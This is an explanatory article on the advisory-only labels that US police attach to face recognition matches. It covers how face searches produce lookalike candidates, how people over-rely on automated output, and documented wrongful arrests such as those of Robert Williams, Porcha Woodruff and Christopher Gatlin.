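# Advisory-only labels on AI output and why people over-rely on it anyway

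## What is an advisory-only label, and what is it supposed to do?

An advisory-only label is a statement, on an AI system's output or in the policy for its use, that the output is advice and that a human must decide. Institutions use these labels when they want a machine's help but want a person to answer for the outcome. Police forces have long used them with face recognition, software that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. They usually call the result an "investigative lead", meaning someone worth investigating rather than an identification.

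The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has searched for suspects in this way since 2011. Its current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), provides that a possible match "shall be treated as an investigative lead only" and "does not by itself establish probable cause to make an arrest". Probable cause is the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest or an arrest warrant. A detective may therefore use the name to begin an inquiry, but needs further evidence before arresting anyone.

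The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (LASD) has a slightly wider rule. Under LASD's *Use of Facial Recognition*, matches are "investigative leads only" and "shall not be used as the sole basis for an arrest or identification". The rule covers witnesses and victims as well as suspects, so a deputy may not treat even a witness's identity as settled just because the software returned a name. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". An officer who follows that advice pursues the match but proves the person's identity in some other way.

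The words "by itself" and "sole" leave room for the match to count as evidence. An officer may add it to other grounds for an arrest, and neither passage specifies how strong those other grounds must be. The lawyer Clare Garvie saw a problem with this in a 2023 article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. Police take leads from many sources, including anonymous tips and occasionally psychics, which is legal as long as they find credible evidence to support the lead. How much support a lead needs depends on how reliable it is, and Garvie found no study that had comprehensively measured the reliability of a whole police search, including both the software and the human reviewer.

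Similar wording appears across the United States. The Honolulu Police Department allows officers to use results "only as a guide for the investigation". A *Police Department Policy* written for deputies describes search results as "advisory in nature and an investigative lead only". The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from DHS, DOJ and OSTP, recommends the same approach to every US police agency. Some agencies also print the label on the result itself. The Michigan State Police, for instance, open each lead report with a warning in capital letters that it "is not a positive identification".

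### How a face search produces a lead

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The officer searches it against a gallery, the database of known faces. In New York the gallery holds arrest and parole photographs.

The software finds the face in the probe image, crops it and shrinks it, often to only 112 by 112 pixels. It then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. The gallery photographs already have templates. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the software usually treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance between two points. The closer the points, the higher the similarity score. The software compares the probe's template with each one in the gallery and returns the highest-scoring faces as a ranked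 list, called the candidate list.

Each developer chooses its own scale for scoring the similarity of two photographs. The National Academies list scales that run from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 19,000. No common standard defines a strong match. A score of 0.9 is easy to read as a percentage, but it does not mean a 90 percent chance that the photographs show the same person.

The next step belongs to a human reviewer, who compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether any of them is the same person. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 procedure for officers, sets out the whole path:

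1. The detective on the case submits one or more images to a specialist unit, with a case number.
2. A specialist confirms that the purpose is an authorised one, selects the probe image and rejects it if the quality is too poor.
3. The specialist runs the search and compares features such as eyes, ears, chin, scars and tattoos by eye.
4. If one candidate looks right, the specialist checks that person's background and passes the candidate to colleagues for peer review.
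5. A supervisor approves or rejects the candidate.
6. After approval, the specialist sends the detective a "possible match report". It carries the probe image and a notice that the match alone is not probable cause.
7. The detective investigates whether the person had anything to do with the crime.

Most requests do not produce a name. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition*, a set of public questions and answers, reports that the unit received 9,850 requests in 2019 and identified 2,510 possible matches, or about one for every four requests. The filtering also means that several people have already agreed on a candidate by the time the detective receives the notice, which gives one name, approved by a supervisor, with a warning attached.

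### Why a search returns faces when the culprit is not in the gallery

Facial recognition software ranks everyone in the gallery by how closely their face resembles the probe image, even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a search is guaranteed to produce a first-ranked face. That face belongs to a lookalike, an innocent person whom the search returns because they resemble the probe image.

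The operator can prevent this by setting a threshold, a minimum similarity score, so that the software returns only the faces above it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example with eight candidates, whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. A reviewer sees all eight without a threshold, but only one with a threshold of 3.0. Grother, who works on face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the search without a threshold "investigation" and the search with one "lights out" identification, because with a threshold the system itself accepts the result as correct.

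Criminal investigators usually work without a threshold, according to the National Academies, because a blurred or badly lit photograph can give the true culprit a low score. In one demonstration with a heavily blurred image and a gallery of 12 million people, most algorithms missed the right person. One ranked that person 16th and another 42nd. A strict threshold would have excluded both leads. Without one, a reviewer must rule out every innocent candidate on the list, including the 15 or 41 whom the software ranked higher.

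Good photographs make the problem much smaller. The UK's National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 police custody photographs. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, the software ranked the right person first every time. Over a fairly wide range of thresholds, it also returned nobody when the person was absent. At a threshold below that range, 5 percent of searches for absent people returned someone, and at one above it, 5 percent of searches for people who were present missed them. The volunteers' faces were in focus and mostly turned towards the camera, which police cannot expect in security camera images of a robber. The laboratory cautioned that poorer images might need a different threshold.

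A high score can also mislead the reviewer. When researchers put a photograph of one adult sister among 12 million strangers and searched with a photograph of the other, every algorithm they tried returned the sister first. Grother also shows a very small image, 32 by 24 pixels, producing a high score against the wrong person. Bhatta and colleagues therefore looked for a clue other than the score. Many galleries hold several photographs of each person. If the first-ranked person is the one in the probe image, that person's other photographs should rank near the top too, whereas a chance resemblance in expression, beard or lighting should not carry over to them. In one of their comparisons, when the top two results were photographs of the same person, the probability that the person sought was in the gallery was about 85 percent, which is useful but leaves about a 15 percent chance that they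 were not.

Checking one face against one document is a different task. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* gives the example of an airport passport gate, where a machine compares the traveller's face with a single photograph to check that they are who they claim to be. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the machine can reject the match.

The more comparisons the software makes, the more false matches it is likely to return. Suppose that it wrongly declares a match in one of every million comparisons between two different people. An impostor with someone else's passport would pass the gate about once in a million attempts, because each attempt involves only one comparison. A search of 12 million strangers at the same setting would return about 12 wrong faces.

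### Relying on a machine too much and too little

The reviewer and the detective are both examples of a human in the loop. The term describes an arrangement in which a person must review or approve a machine's output before it has effect. Whether the arrangement prevents mistakes depends on when the person follows the machine:

- **Over-reliance** is following a machine's output when it is wrong.
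- **Under-reliance** is rejecting a machine's output when it is right.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, is one possible cause of over-reliance. The two are distinct because a careful person can also follow a wrong output, for example when all the available evidence happens to agree with it.

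Researchers divide the mistakes people make by over-relying on machines into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong suggestion, as when a detective arrests a lookalike. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fault because no warning light came on, or a detective drops a promising suspect because the suspect's face was not on the candidate list. Police labels are meant to prevent commission errors. A warning that a match is only a lead does not help an officer whose search returned nothing useful.

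### How to measure over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, an experimenter needs cases with known answers and a record of how people do on them with and without the machine's advice. In a hypothetical experiment, a participant judges whether the two photographs in each of 100 pairs show the same person. The machine also gives an answer for each pair, and 10 of its answers are wrong.

| Correct answers | Machine wrong (10 cases) | Machine right (90 cases) | All 100 cases |
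|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 7 | 72 | 79 |
| Person with the machine | 3 | 86 | 89 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Change in the person's score due to advice | −4 | +14 | +10 |

In the 10 cases where the machine was wrong, the person would have answered 7 correctly alone but answered only 3 correctly with the machine's advice. Because there are only two possible answers, the other 7 responses matched the machine's mistake, so the rate of over-reliance is 7 in 10. The person would have made 3 errors without the advice, so the advice added 4.

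In the other 90 cases, the advice raised the person's right answers from 72 to 86, and the person rejected good advice only 4 times. Overall, the person got 10 more answers right with the advice than without it. An institution that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the machine had improved its work, but it would miss that the person had become much worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which is the person's job under an advisory-only label.

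The person and the machine together scored 89, one fewer than the machine alone, because the person corrected three of its errors but overruled it four times when it was right. Perfectly appropriate reliance would have scored 100.

Whether such advice is worth having depends on how serious the mistakes are. The advice gained 14 correct answers and lost 4, so it does more harm than good if each lost answer matters more than 3.5 times (14 ÷ 4) as much as each gained one. A wrong "same person" answer that leads to an arrest could easily exceed that ratio.

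The second concerns how often the machine is wrong. With the advice, people gave 4 fewer correct answers per 10 when the machine was wrong and 14 more per 90 when it was right. If people kept behaving the same way, the two effects would cancel out at an error rate of 28 percent (0.28 × 4/10 = 0.72 × 14/90). A police force that often searches for people who are not in its gallery could exceed that rate, even with software that performs almost perfectly on people who are.

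### What has to be true for a label to work

A printed warning can prevent an arrest only by changing what its reader does next. For that to happen, the reader must notice the label, understand it, be able to check the output by other means, and have a reason to do so. Each of these assumptions could hold in one workplace and fail in another. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the rest, all four would hold in only about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

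Whether people notice the label depends on where it appears. The NYPD attaches its notice to the match report in the case file, where a detective who opens the report can see it. A colleague who only hears the name of the match won't see the notice, and a judge reading a warrant application will learn of it only if the officer mentions it there.

An officer can read the label and still not fully understand it. The officer may know exactly what the legal phrase "not probable cause" means without knowing that the first-ranked face can be a stranger's, or that a score of 0.9 is not a probability. Such an officer might look for further evidence while already feeling sure of the answer.

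Whether the third assumption holds depends more on the case than on the officer. Location records, fingerprints or a solid alibi can test a match without relying on how the person looks. But in a minor theft where the only evidence is one blurred video, the officer may have nothing to check the match against except the same face. The officer then has to either close the case or disregard the label and treat the match as more than a lead.

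Checking also takes time, and the officer has to think it is worth the time. One reason to check is to avoid arresting an innocent person. Another is to avoid discipline, since under the NYPD's policy, misuse of face recognition can bring administrative and possibly criminal penalties. A heavy caseload discourages checking, and so does a long run of correct matches. An officer who has checked 20 leads and found nothing wrong with any of them has less reason, based on that experience, to check the next one.

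## What happened when police were told that a face match was only a lead?

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of arrests that began with a face search, found that at least 15 US police departments had arrested people based on a face match alone, or on a match and somebody's opinion that the faces looked alike. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. The reporters checked whether police also had independent evidence, meaning that the software's choice of a suspect did not affect the chance that the evidence would point to that person. A fingerprint on a stolen object is independent, but a detective's view that the suspect resembles the man in the video is not, because the software returned the suspect for that resemblance.

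### Arrests without independent evidence

The reporters used government contracts, news reports and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty of these shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

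Some officers wrote about the software's suggestions as if they were facts. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another, they wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. In several cases the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the faces, or a witness who recognised the suspect's photograph.

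Fifteen out of 23 is 65 percent, but that is not an estimate for US police as a whole, because departments that keep detailed records and hand them over may differ from those that don't. The investigation could not classify the other 52 departments, so the share among all 75 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if none of those 52 had made such arrests, to 89 percent, if all of them had. The figure also counts departments rather than arrests, so a force with one uncorroborated arrest counts the same as a force with dozens.

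A suspect arrested without independent evidence was not necessarily innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, one of four people police arrested this way pleaded guilty. But the investigation shows that a written duty to corroborate was not enough to stop officers from making arrests without corroboration.

*A Forensic Without the Science*, a report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, similarly found that police had used face recognition as probable cause "despite assurances to the contrary". It warned that the software and the people who use it may compound each other's mistakes, as happened in Detroit.

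### Robert Williams and the warning in red ink

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and the brim of a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later a detective requested a face search using a still from the video. The Michigan State Police ran the search, and it led to Robert Williams, who had not been in the shop since 2014.

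A trained state examiner had picked Williams's photograph out of hundreds that the software returned. In sworn testimony in 2023, quoted by The Washington Post, the examiner said, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern", and also cited the thickness of the lips and cheeks. Expert review is supposed to remove lookalikes from the candidate list, but this examiner selected one and could give detailed reasons for the choice.

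The fullest account of what followed is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, filed on Williams's behalf. It gives his side of the dispute but quotes the police documents. The state's report to Detroit carried the usual warning that a match is not a positive identification, along with a statement that police needed to investigate further to establish probable cause. The words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" were in red.

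The report did not include a similarity score or any of the other candidates. The matching photograph came from an expired driving licence, and the search had not returned Williams's newer licence photograph as a likely match. A reader of the report therefore had a general warning but little information about how doubtful this match was.

Detroit's own rules changed while the case was open:

| Date | The investigation | Detroit's rules on face recognition |
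|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The state police send Williams's name, with the red warning | None |
| April 2019 | No progress | A training directive and a written procedure take effect |
| May 2019 | A new detective takes over | The April rules |
| July 2019 | The detective arranges a photo lineup and requests a warrant | The April rules |
| August 2019 | A magistrate approves the warrant | The April rules |
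| September 2019 | The warrant is outstanding | A stricter policy bars face searches in non-violent thefts |
| January 2020 | Police arrest Williams | The September policy |

At the time of the search, the only warning was the one on the state's report. Detroit had its own rules by the time the new detective relied on the match. The April procedure required a colleague to review each match, but according to the complaint, the department never made detectives apply the new rules to searches they had already run. The September policy, which the ACLU quotes, repeated the state's warning that a result is "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION".

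The detective did look for more evidence. He tried to arrange a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at photographs of the suspect and several people known to be innocent. When the shop's employees did not take part, he turned to a security consultant who had seen the events only on video. Another detective told the consultant that face recognition had already produced a match. The consultant then compared the six photographs with a still from the video and chose Williams.

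In the warrant request, the detective called the search result a "hit" and the consultant's choice an identification, without mentioning that the consultant was not an eyewitness. A supervisor who worked mainly in administration and had no investigative experience signed the request. The prosecutors and the magistrate approved it without receiving the video.

Police had other ways to check the match. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. The detective suspected the same thief of robbing other shops, and police had a licence plate from those thefts with no connection to Williams. Officers still arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The then police chief later called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

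The warning called for further investigation, and the detective did add a second item to the file before asking for a warrant. But that item came from the same blurred video as the first. The warning did not specify what evidence would be enough, so a weak check could look like compliance.

### Nijeer Parks and the evidence from the scene

The Detroit police had collected no fingerprints or DNA, but police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had both. They arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in February 2019 after a face match, although the fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to another potential suspect.

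Accounts differ on how much the police knew when they arrested Parks. The Washington Post reports that they did so even though the physical evidence clearly pointed elsewhere. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, wrote in 2026 that the police did not wait for the laboratory results. Even in this less damning account, officers treated the match as good enough to act on while a better test was under way.

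Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The Post found no sign that anyone had charged the man the fingerprints and DNA pointed to. If he was the robber, he stayed free because police followed the wrong lead, which also sent an innocent man to jail.

Neither account mentions a warning on the match, so the case is evidence that a match can take the place of an investigation, but not that officers ignored a warning. It also shows that being able to check a match is of little use if police act before the check is complete.

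### Kimberlee Williams and the missing caveats

A warning can also fail to reach the officer who needs it. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers at branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators. A member of the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

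According to Yu and Wessler, the bank's investigator gave the name to police in Montgomery County and told them that the identification came from "facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told the other two forces only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case.

By then, an unknown person's search result was being described as a recognition by an unnamed observer. Nothing in that message would have led a detective to treat the name as a software lead. Police in Montgomery County also suspected the named person, which looked like a second reason to believe the match, but their suspicion rested on the same search.

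Yu and Wessler mention no warning at any point in this chain. If the person who ran the search saw one, it was not passed on with the name.

The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts listed locations in Oklahoma. One withdrawal involved a fraudulent cheque made out to a name that was not any account holder's, and nobody investigated that name. According to Yu and Wessler, the police also hid from the court that they had relied on face recognition.

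Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021, when Williams was with her daughter on a food delivery. Williams spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland and lost her job. Yu and Wessler's organisation represents her and is asking the three Maryland forces to change their policies, so their account, like the Detroit complaint, comes from one side.

### Angela Lipps, Randal Quran Reid and arrests far from the crime

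Distance should have raised doubts in other cases too. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. According to *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, an article on the lawyer's blog The Civil Rights Lawyer, the marshals took her from her home and she was extradited to Fargo, but for months nobody checked whether she was the person the police wanted.

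Lipps spent six months in jail and later sued. In *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, McConvey (2026) reports her central allegation that the North Dakota police relied on the match as probable cause without corroborating it. The allegation concerns missing evidence rather than a particular warning, so it does not establish that the Fargo officers had read one.

Randal Quran Reid's arrest in November 2022 came about in the same way, when Georgia police acted on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana. Yu and Wessler write that the police in both cases appear not to have checked whether the suspect could have been in the right state at the time. A Louisiana police department later agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the resulting lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

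These arrests involved officers who had no part in the original search. A marshal or military base guard who finds an outstanding warrant is acting on a court order and would not normally reopen the investigation behind it. The label has to work before the warrant is issued, because afterward even a careful arresting officer may never learn that the case began with a face match.

### The Jacksonville arrests

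By late 2026, journalists and lawyers had described three wrongful arrests in or near Jacksonville, Florida. The first case began in November 2023, when a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran images from the restaurant's cameras through face recognition software for the Jacksonville Beach police, a separate force. The software gave a 93 percent match with Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. According to a police report described in Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, two witnesses then picked Dillon from a photo lineup.

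Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists three facts that police left out when they asked for the warrant: a restaurant employee had called the suspect a "regular", Dillon had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of licence plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the lineup could not make up for the false match, because Dillon's photograph was in the lineup only because of that match.

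Two of the agencies that Dillon sued agree that a face match is only a lead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told Action News Jax that if an officer offered a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the search system, takes the same position in its reply to the lawsuit. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* adds that Pinellas had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to train its officers before they used the system. These statements from the two agencies came after Dillon's arrest, so they don't show what the investigating officer had been told at the time.

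Jalil Richardson's case became public in June 2026. A man in Jacksonville had bought a car in a supermarket car park in April 2025 and then discovered it was stolen. Facial recognition software returned Richardson as an 85 percent match for the seller. Lancaster (2026) reports in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and that time cards placed him at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

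Richardson told reporters that the police had never checked whether he was in Florida, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Officers in this case and Dillon's may have mistaken the percentages for probabilities and so thought such a check was less urgent.

The third case became public in September 2026. A deputy from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a man, identified by reporters only as Nick, after a sting operation against adults who solicit children online. He had committed no crime. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the cost to him at $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the city's wrongful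 arrests to police who treated candidate matches as probable cause instead of as leads.

In October, Webster-Bass (2026) reported in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that prosecutors had not put the deputy on their Brady List, a roster of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesman said officers generally go on the list for offences such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes". So over-relying on a match, even with severe consequences, does not by itself put an officer on the list. The distinction is reasonable for a list about honesty, and an officer can face discipline in other ways.

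### How many wrongful arrests are known

The ACLU counts the publicly known cases in which US police wrongly arrested someone because of an incorrect face match. In April 2024 Wessler, the lawyer who later wrote about Kimberlee Williams, put the number at seven or more. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 that June. The fifteenth appears to be Richardson, because Lancaster reports that the new total includes both him and Dillon, and Dillon was already among the 14. Adding Nick would bring the total to 16.

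Other counts differ slightly. Futurism quotes a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who called Richardson's the 14th known case. The Washington Post counted eight in January 2025, but it included Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's list.

Vernau's case shows that the two organisations count different things. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the same day. He spent three days in jail because, according to his lawyer, the police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

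The ACLU's list covers wrong matches, whereas the Post's covers wrongful arrests that followed any match, correct or not. The Post's definition suits a study of labels better, because a rule requiring other evidence before an arrest should protect an innocent person even if the software identified them correctly.

The number of known wrongful arrests rose from seven to 15 in two years partly because lawyers and journalists discovered older cases. Nine of the people on the ACLU's later list had already been arrested by April 2024, when it knew of only seven. Kimberlee Williams's case took about five years to become public.

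Most of the people on these lists are Black, including seven of the eight the Post counted. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as it misidentified white men. The best current algorithms show much smaller differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Dillon is white, so the problem also affects people outside the groups for whom the software has performed worst.

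### The case that the failures are few

Police forces and other supporters of face recognition see these arrests as rare exceptions. Yu and Wessler acknowledge that when Robert Williams sued Detroit in 2021, supporters described his arrest as an isolated mistake. Fifteen cases in about seven years is a small number compared with the NYPD's 2,510 possible matches in 2019 alone.

Police also credit face recognition with solving difficult cases. The best-known example is the investigation of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Federal investigators combined face recognition with phone location records, social media posts and other evidence, as investigators are supposed to do when a match is only a lead. But they had far more evidence to draw on than a detective usually has in a shoplifting case.

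Some police forces blame the user rather than the software or the label. The Michigan State Police told The Washington Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate the leads it sends them. The St. Louis County police said they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review these cases, but a detective investigating an assault there arrested Christopher Gatlin without such evidence. In Dillon's case, the Jacksonville Beach police told Action News Jax that the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the state attorney's office.

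There is much truth in this defence. The Post concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of the eight people before their arrest. But the label is meant to make officers do that work. If each wrongful arrest happened because an officer did not follow the label, it is hard to call the label a reliable safeguard.

### The missing numbers

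Nobody can judge how often labels fail without knowing how many searches the police run. Most departments are not required to report that they use face recognition, and few record its use. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. Hundreds more in Michigan and Florida can use statewide systems, but nobody knows how many do.

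The number of wrong leads that officers checked and dropped is also missing, and it matters even more. The label worked in those cases, but they produced no arrest or lawsuit for a journalist to find. Without that number, the known wrongful arrests can't show how often officers acted on a wrong lead. Suppose the 15 people on the ACLU's list were the only ones police had wrongly arrested. Officers would have acted on 15 percent of their wrong leads if they had received 100, but on only 0.15 percent if they had received 10,000.

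The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown. Only seven states have a law that explicitly requires police or prosecutors to disclose that they used face recognition. In many of the cases The Washington Post reviewed, police wrote in the complaint only that the suspect "has been identified". The Post added in a summary for a journalism award that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the search. Defendants who don't know about the search can't challenge it, and the ACLU and newspapers are unlikely to hear of their cases.

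Known cases also tend to be ones that ended well enough for the error to come out. Prosecutors or courts eventually dismissed all eight cases on the Post's list. An innocent person who accepted a plea bargain to get out of jail would probably not appear on any such list.

Finally, none of these investigations compared similar police forces with and without a label. Forces that print warnings have arrested innocent people, so a label can fail even when it is explicit and printed in red. But the same forces might have arrested more innocent people without the warnings, and these cases cannot show how many arrests the labels prevented.

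## Why does a second check after a match so often confirm the mistake?

When officers follow a label's instruction to investigate further, they often do a quick check, either by showing a witness a photo lineup or by comparing the two pictures themselves. Both checks test whether the suspect looks like the culprit. The software selected the suspect for that resemblance, so an innocent lookalike is likely to pass.

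In a letter to the Maryland State Police, the ACLU of Maryland lists six people, including Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police arrested on warrants supported only by a false match and a mistaken human identification. Parks's arrest was another that police made despite a written warning. The letter quotes the warning the officer in his case received: "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST".

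### How fillers protect an innocent suspect

The lineups in these cases typically had six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers. A witness who remembers little and guesses will usually pick a filler. Police already know the fillers are innocent, so the mistake harms nobody and shows that the witness is unreliable. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* describes how good fillers draw mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect. This protection works only if every filler is a plausible alternative, so that only a memory of the culprit could single out the suspect.

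Witnesses often make such mistakes. In field studies with a combined sample of 6,734, they picked a filler 24 percent of the time, according to *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a psychologist's presentation on eyewitness evidence.

A face search weakens the protection that lineup fillers provide, because the software may have chosen the suspect from millions of photographs, while an officer chooses the fillers by hand from a much smaller set. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit detective, quotes an expert on the Williams lineup who thought it "highly probable" that Williams looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post that witnesses shown such a lineup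 are "of course" going to pick the suspect, and that police may effectively "trick" them, whether the police realise it or not.

In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, Colloff, Wade and Strange showed 8,925 people either a lineup that let a suspect with a distinctive feature stand out or one that used one of three police techniques to make it fair. People who saw the unfair lineups were more willing to pick the suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Software hadn't selected the suspects, so the experiment can't show how often a witness would pick a lookalike found by a face search.

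### Christopher Gatlin and the recorded lineup

Outsiders rarely get to see how a witness settled on a photograph. In Christopher Gatlin's case, an officer's body camera recorded it.

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. The attack left Feldman with a brain injury and almost no memory of it. Matthew Shute, a transit detective, studied the surveillance footage, visited homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly, but could not identify the attackers. Months later, Shute tried a face search on a still in which a hood and a surgical mask hid part of one man's face.

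The software's manual called for a high-quality image. The city's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. The search returned several people from a gallery of more than 250,000 police photographs, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene.

In August 2021, officers brought six photographs to Feldman's apartment building. Feldman said he remembered very little. According to The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, he also told them, "I don't want to put the wrong person in jail." He discarded the photographs one by one until he was choosing between Gatlin and another man. Then he discarded Gatlin's photograph, pointed to the other man's, and said, "I want to say it's him."

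The other man was a filler, so the detectives should have concluded that Feldman could not identify his attacker. They did not accept the answer straight away, and Feldman took Gatlin's photograph back, saying he wasn't sure. Matthew Welle, a city detective, told him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman said the man might have worn a hat, Welle encouraged him to put his hands on the photographs and picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman chose Gatlin and looked at the officer. "Okay!" Welle said, and had him circle the photograph and sign it.

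Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint against Gatlin six days later. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

A police report had referred to the recording, but the defence learned of it only when an officer mentioned it in pre-trial testimony, months after the arrest. Judge Brian May watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. May found that the detectives had pushed Feldman for an answer after he said he couldn't remember. They had brought in another officer to run the lineup impartially, but Welle had interfered by suggesting which photograph showed their suspect. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify someone, Shute said, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the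 charges the following month.

### Porcha Woodruff and Michael Oliver

Detectives who steered a witness deserve much of the blame for Gatlin's arrest. Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is harder to explain that way. By then, officers had worked for over three years under Detroit's written warning to establish any connection to a crime through "further investigation", and the detective on this case did quite a lot of it.

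According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), an armed man stole Laurence Walker's car shortly after Walker dropped off a woman he had met that day. Petrol station cameras filmed a woman returning Walker's stolen phone. A police investigator ran a face search on a still from the video and narrowed 73 candidates to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The next day Walker picked Woodruff from a lineup. He said he recognised her because he had spent "multiple hours" with the woman he met that day, though he had also told police that the woman might have drugged him.

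The detective interviewed Walker twice, obtained more video and checked Woodruff's criminal record. But the interviews and video mostly concerned what the woman in the video had done. Only the match and the lineup connected Woodruff to her. If anything, the criminal record suggested that Woodruff was a different person, because it listed an upper-arm tattoo that the detective had not seen on the woman.

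Police had another way to look for her. The day before the lineup, they arrested a man driving the stolen car. He recognised the woman's picture, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The court's order mentions no attempt to trace her through that account.

When officers brought Woodruff in, the detective realised at once that she was the wrong person, because she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. By then a magistrate had signed the warrant, and the detective said she could not "just disregard" it. Woodruff went to hospital with contractions after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges in March.

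Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective failed in August 2025. Her lawyer had declined to argue that the face search tainted the lineup, so Judge Judith Levy did not decide that question. She did indicate that she found the ACLU's arguments about the technology compelling. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the lawyer planned to appeal.

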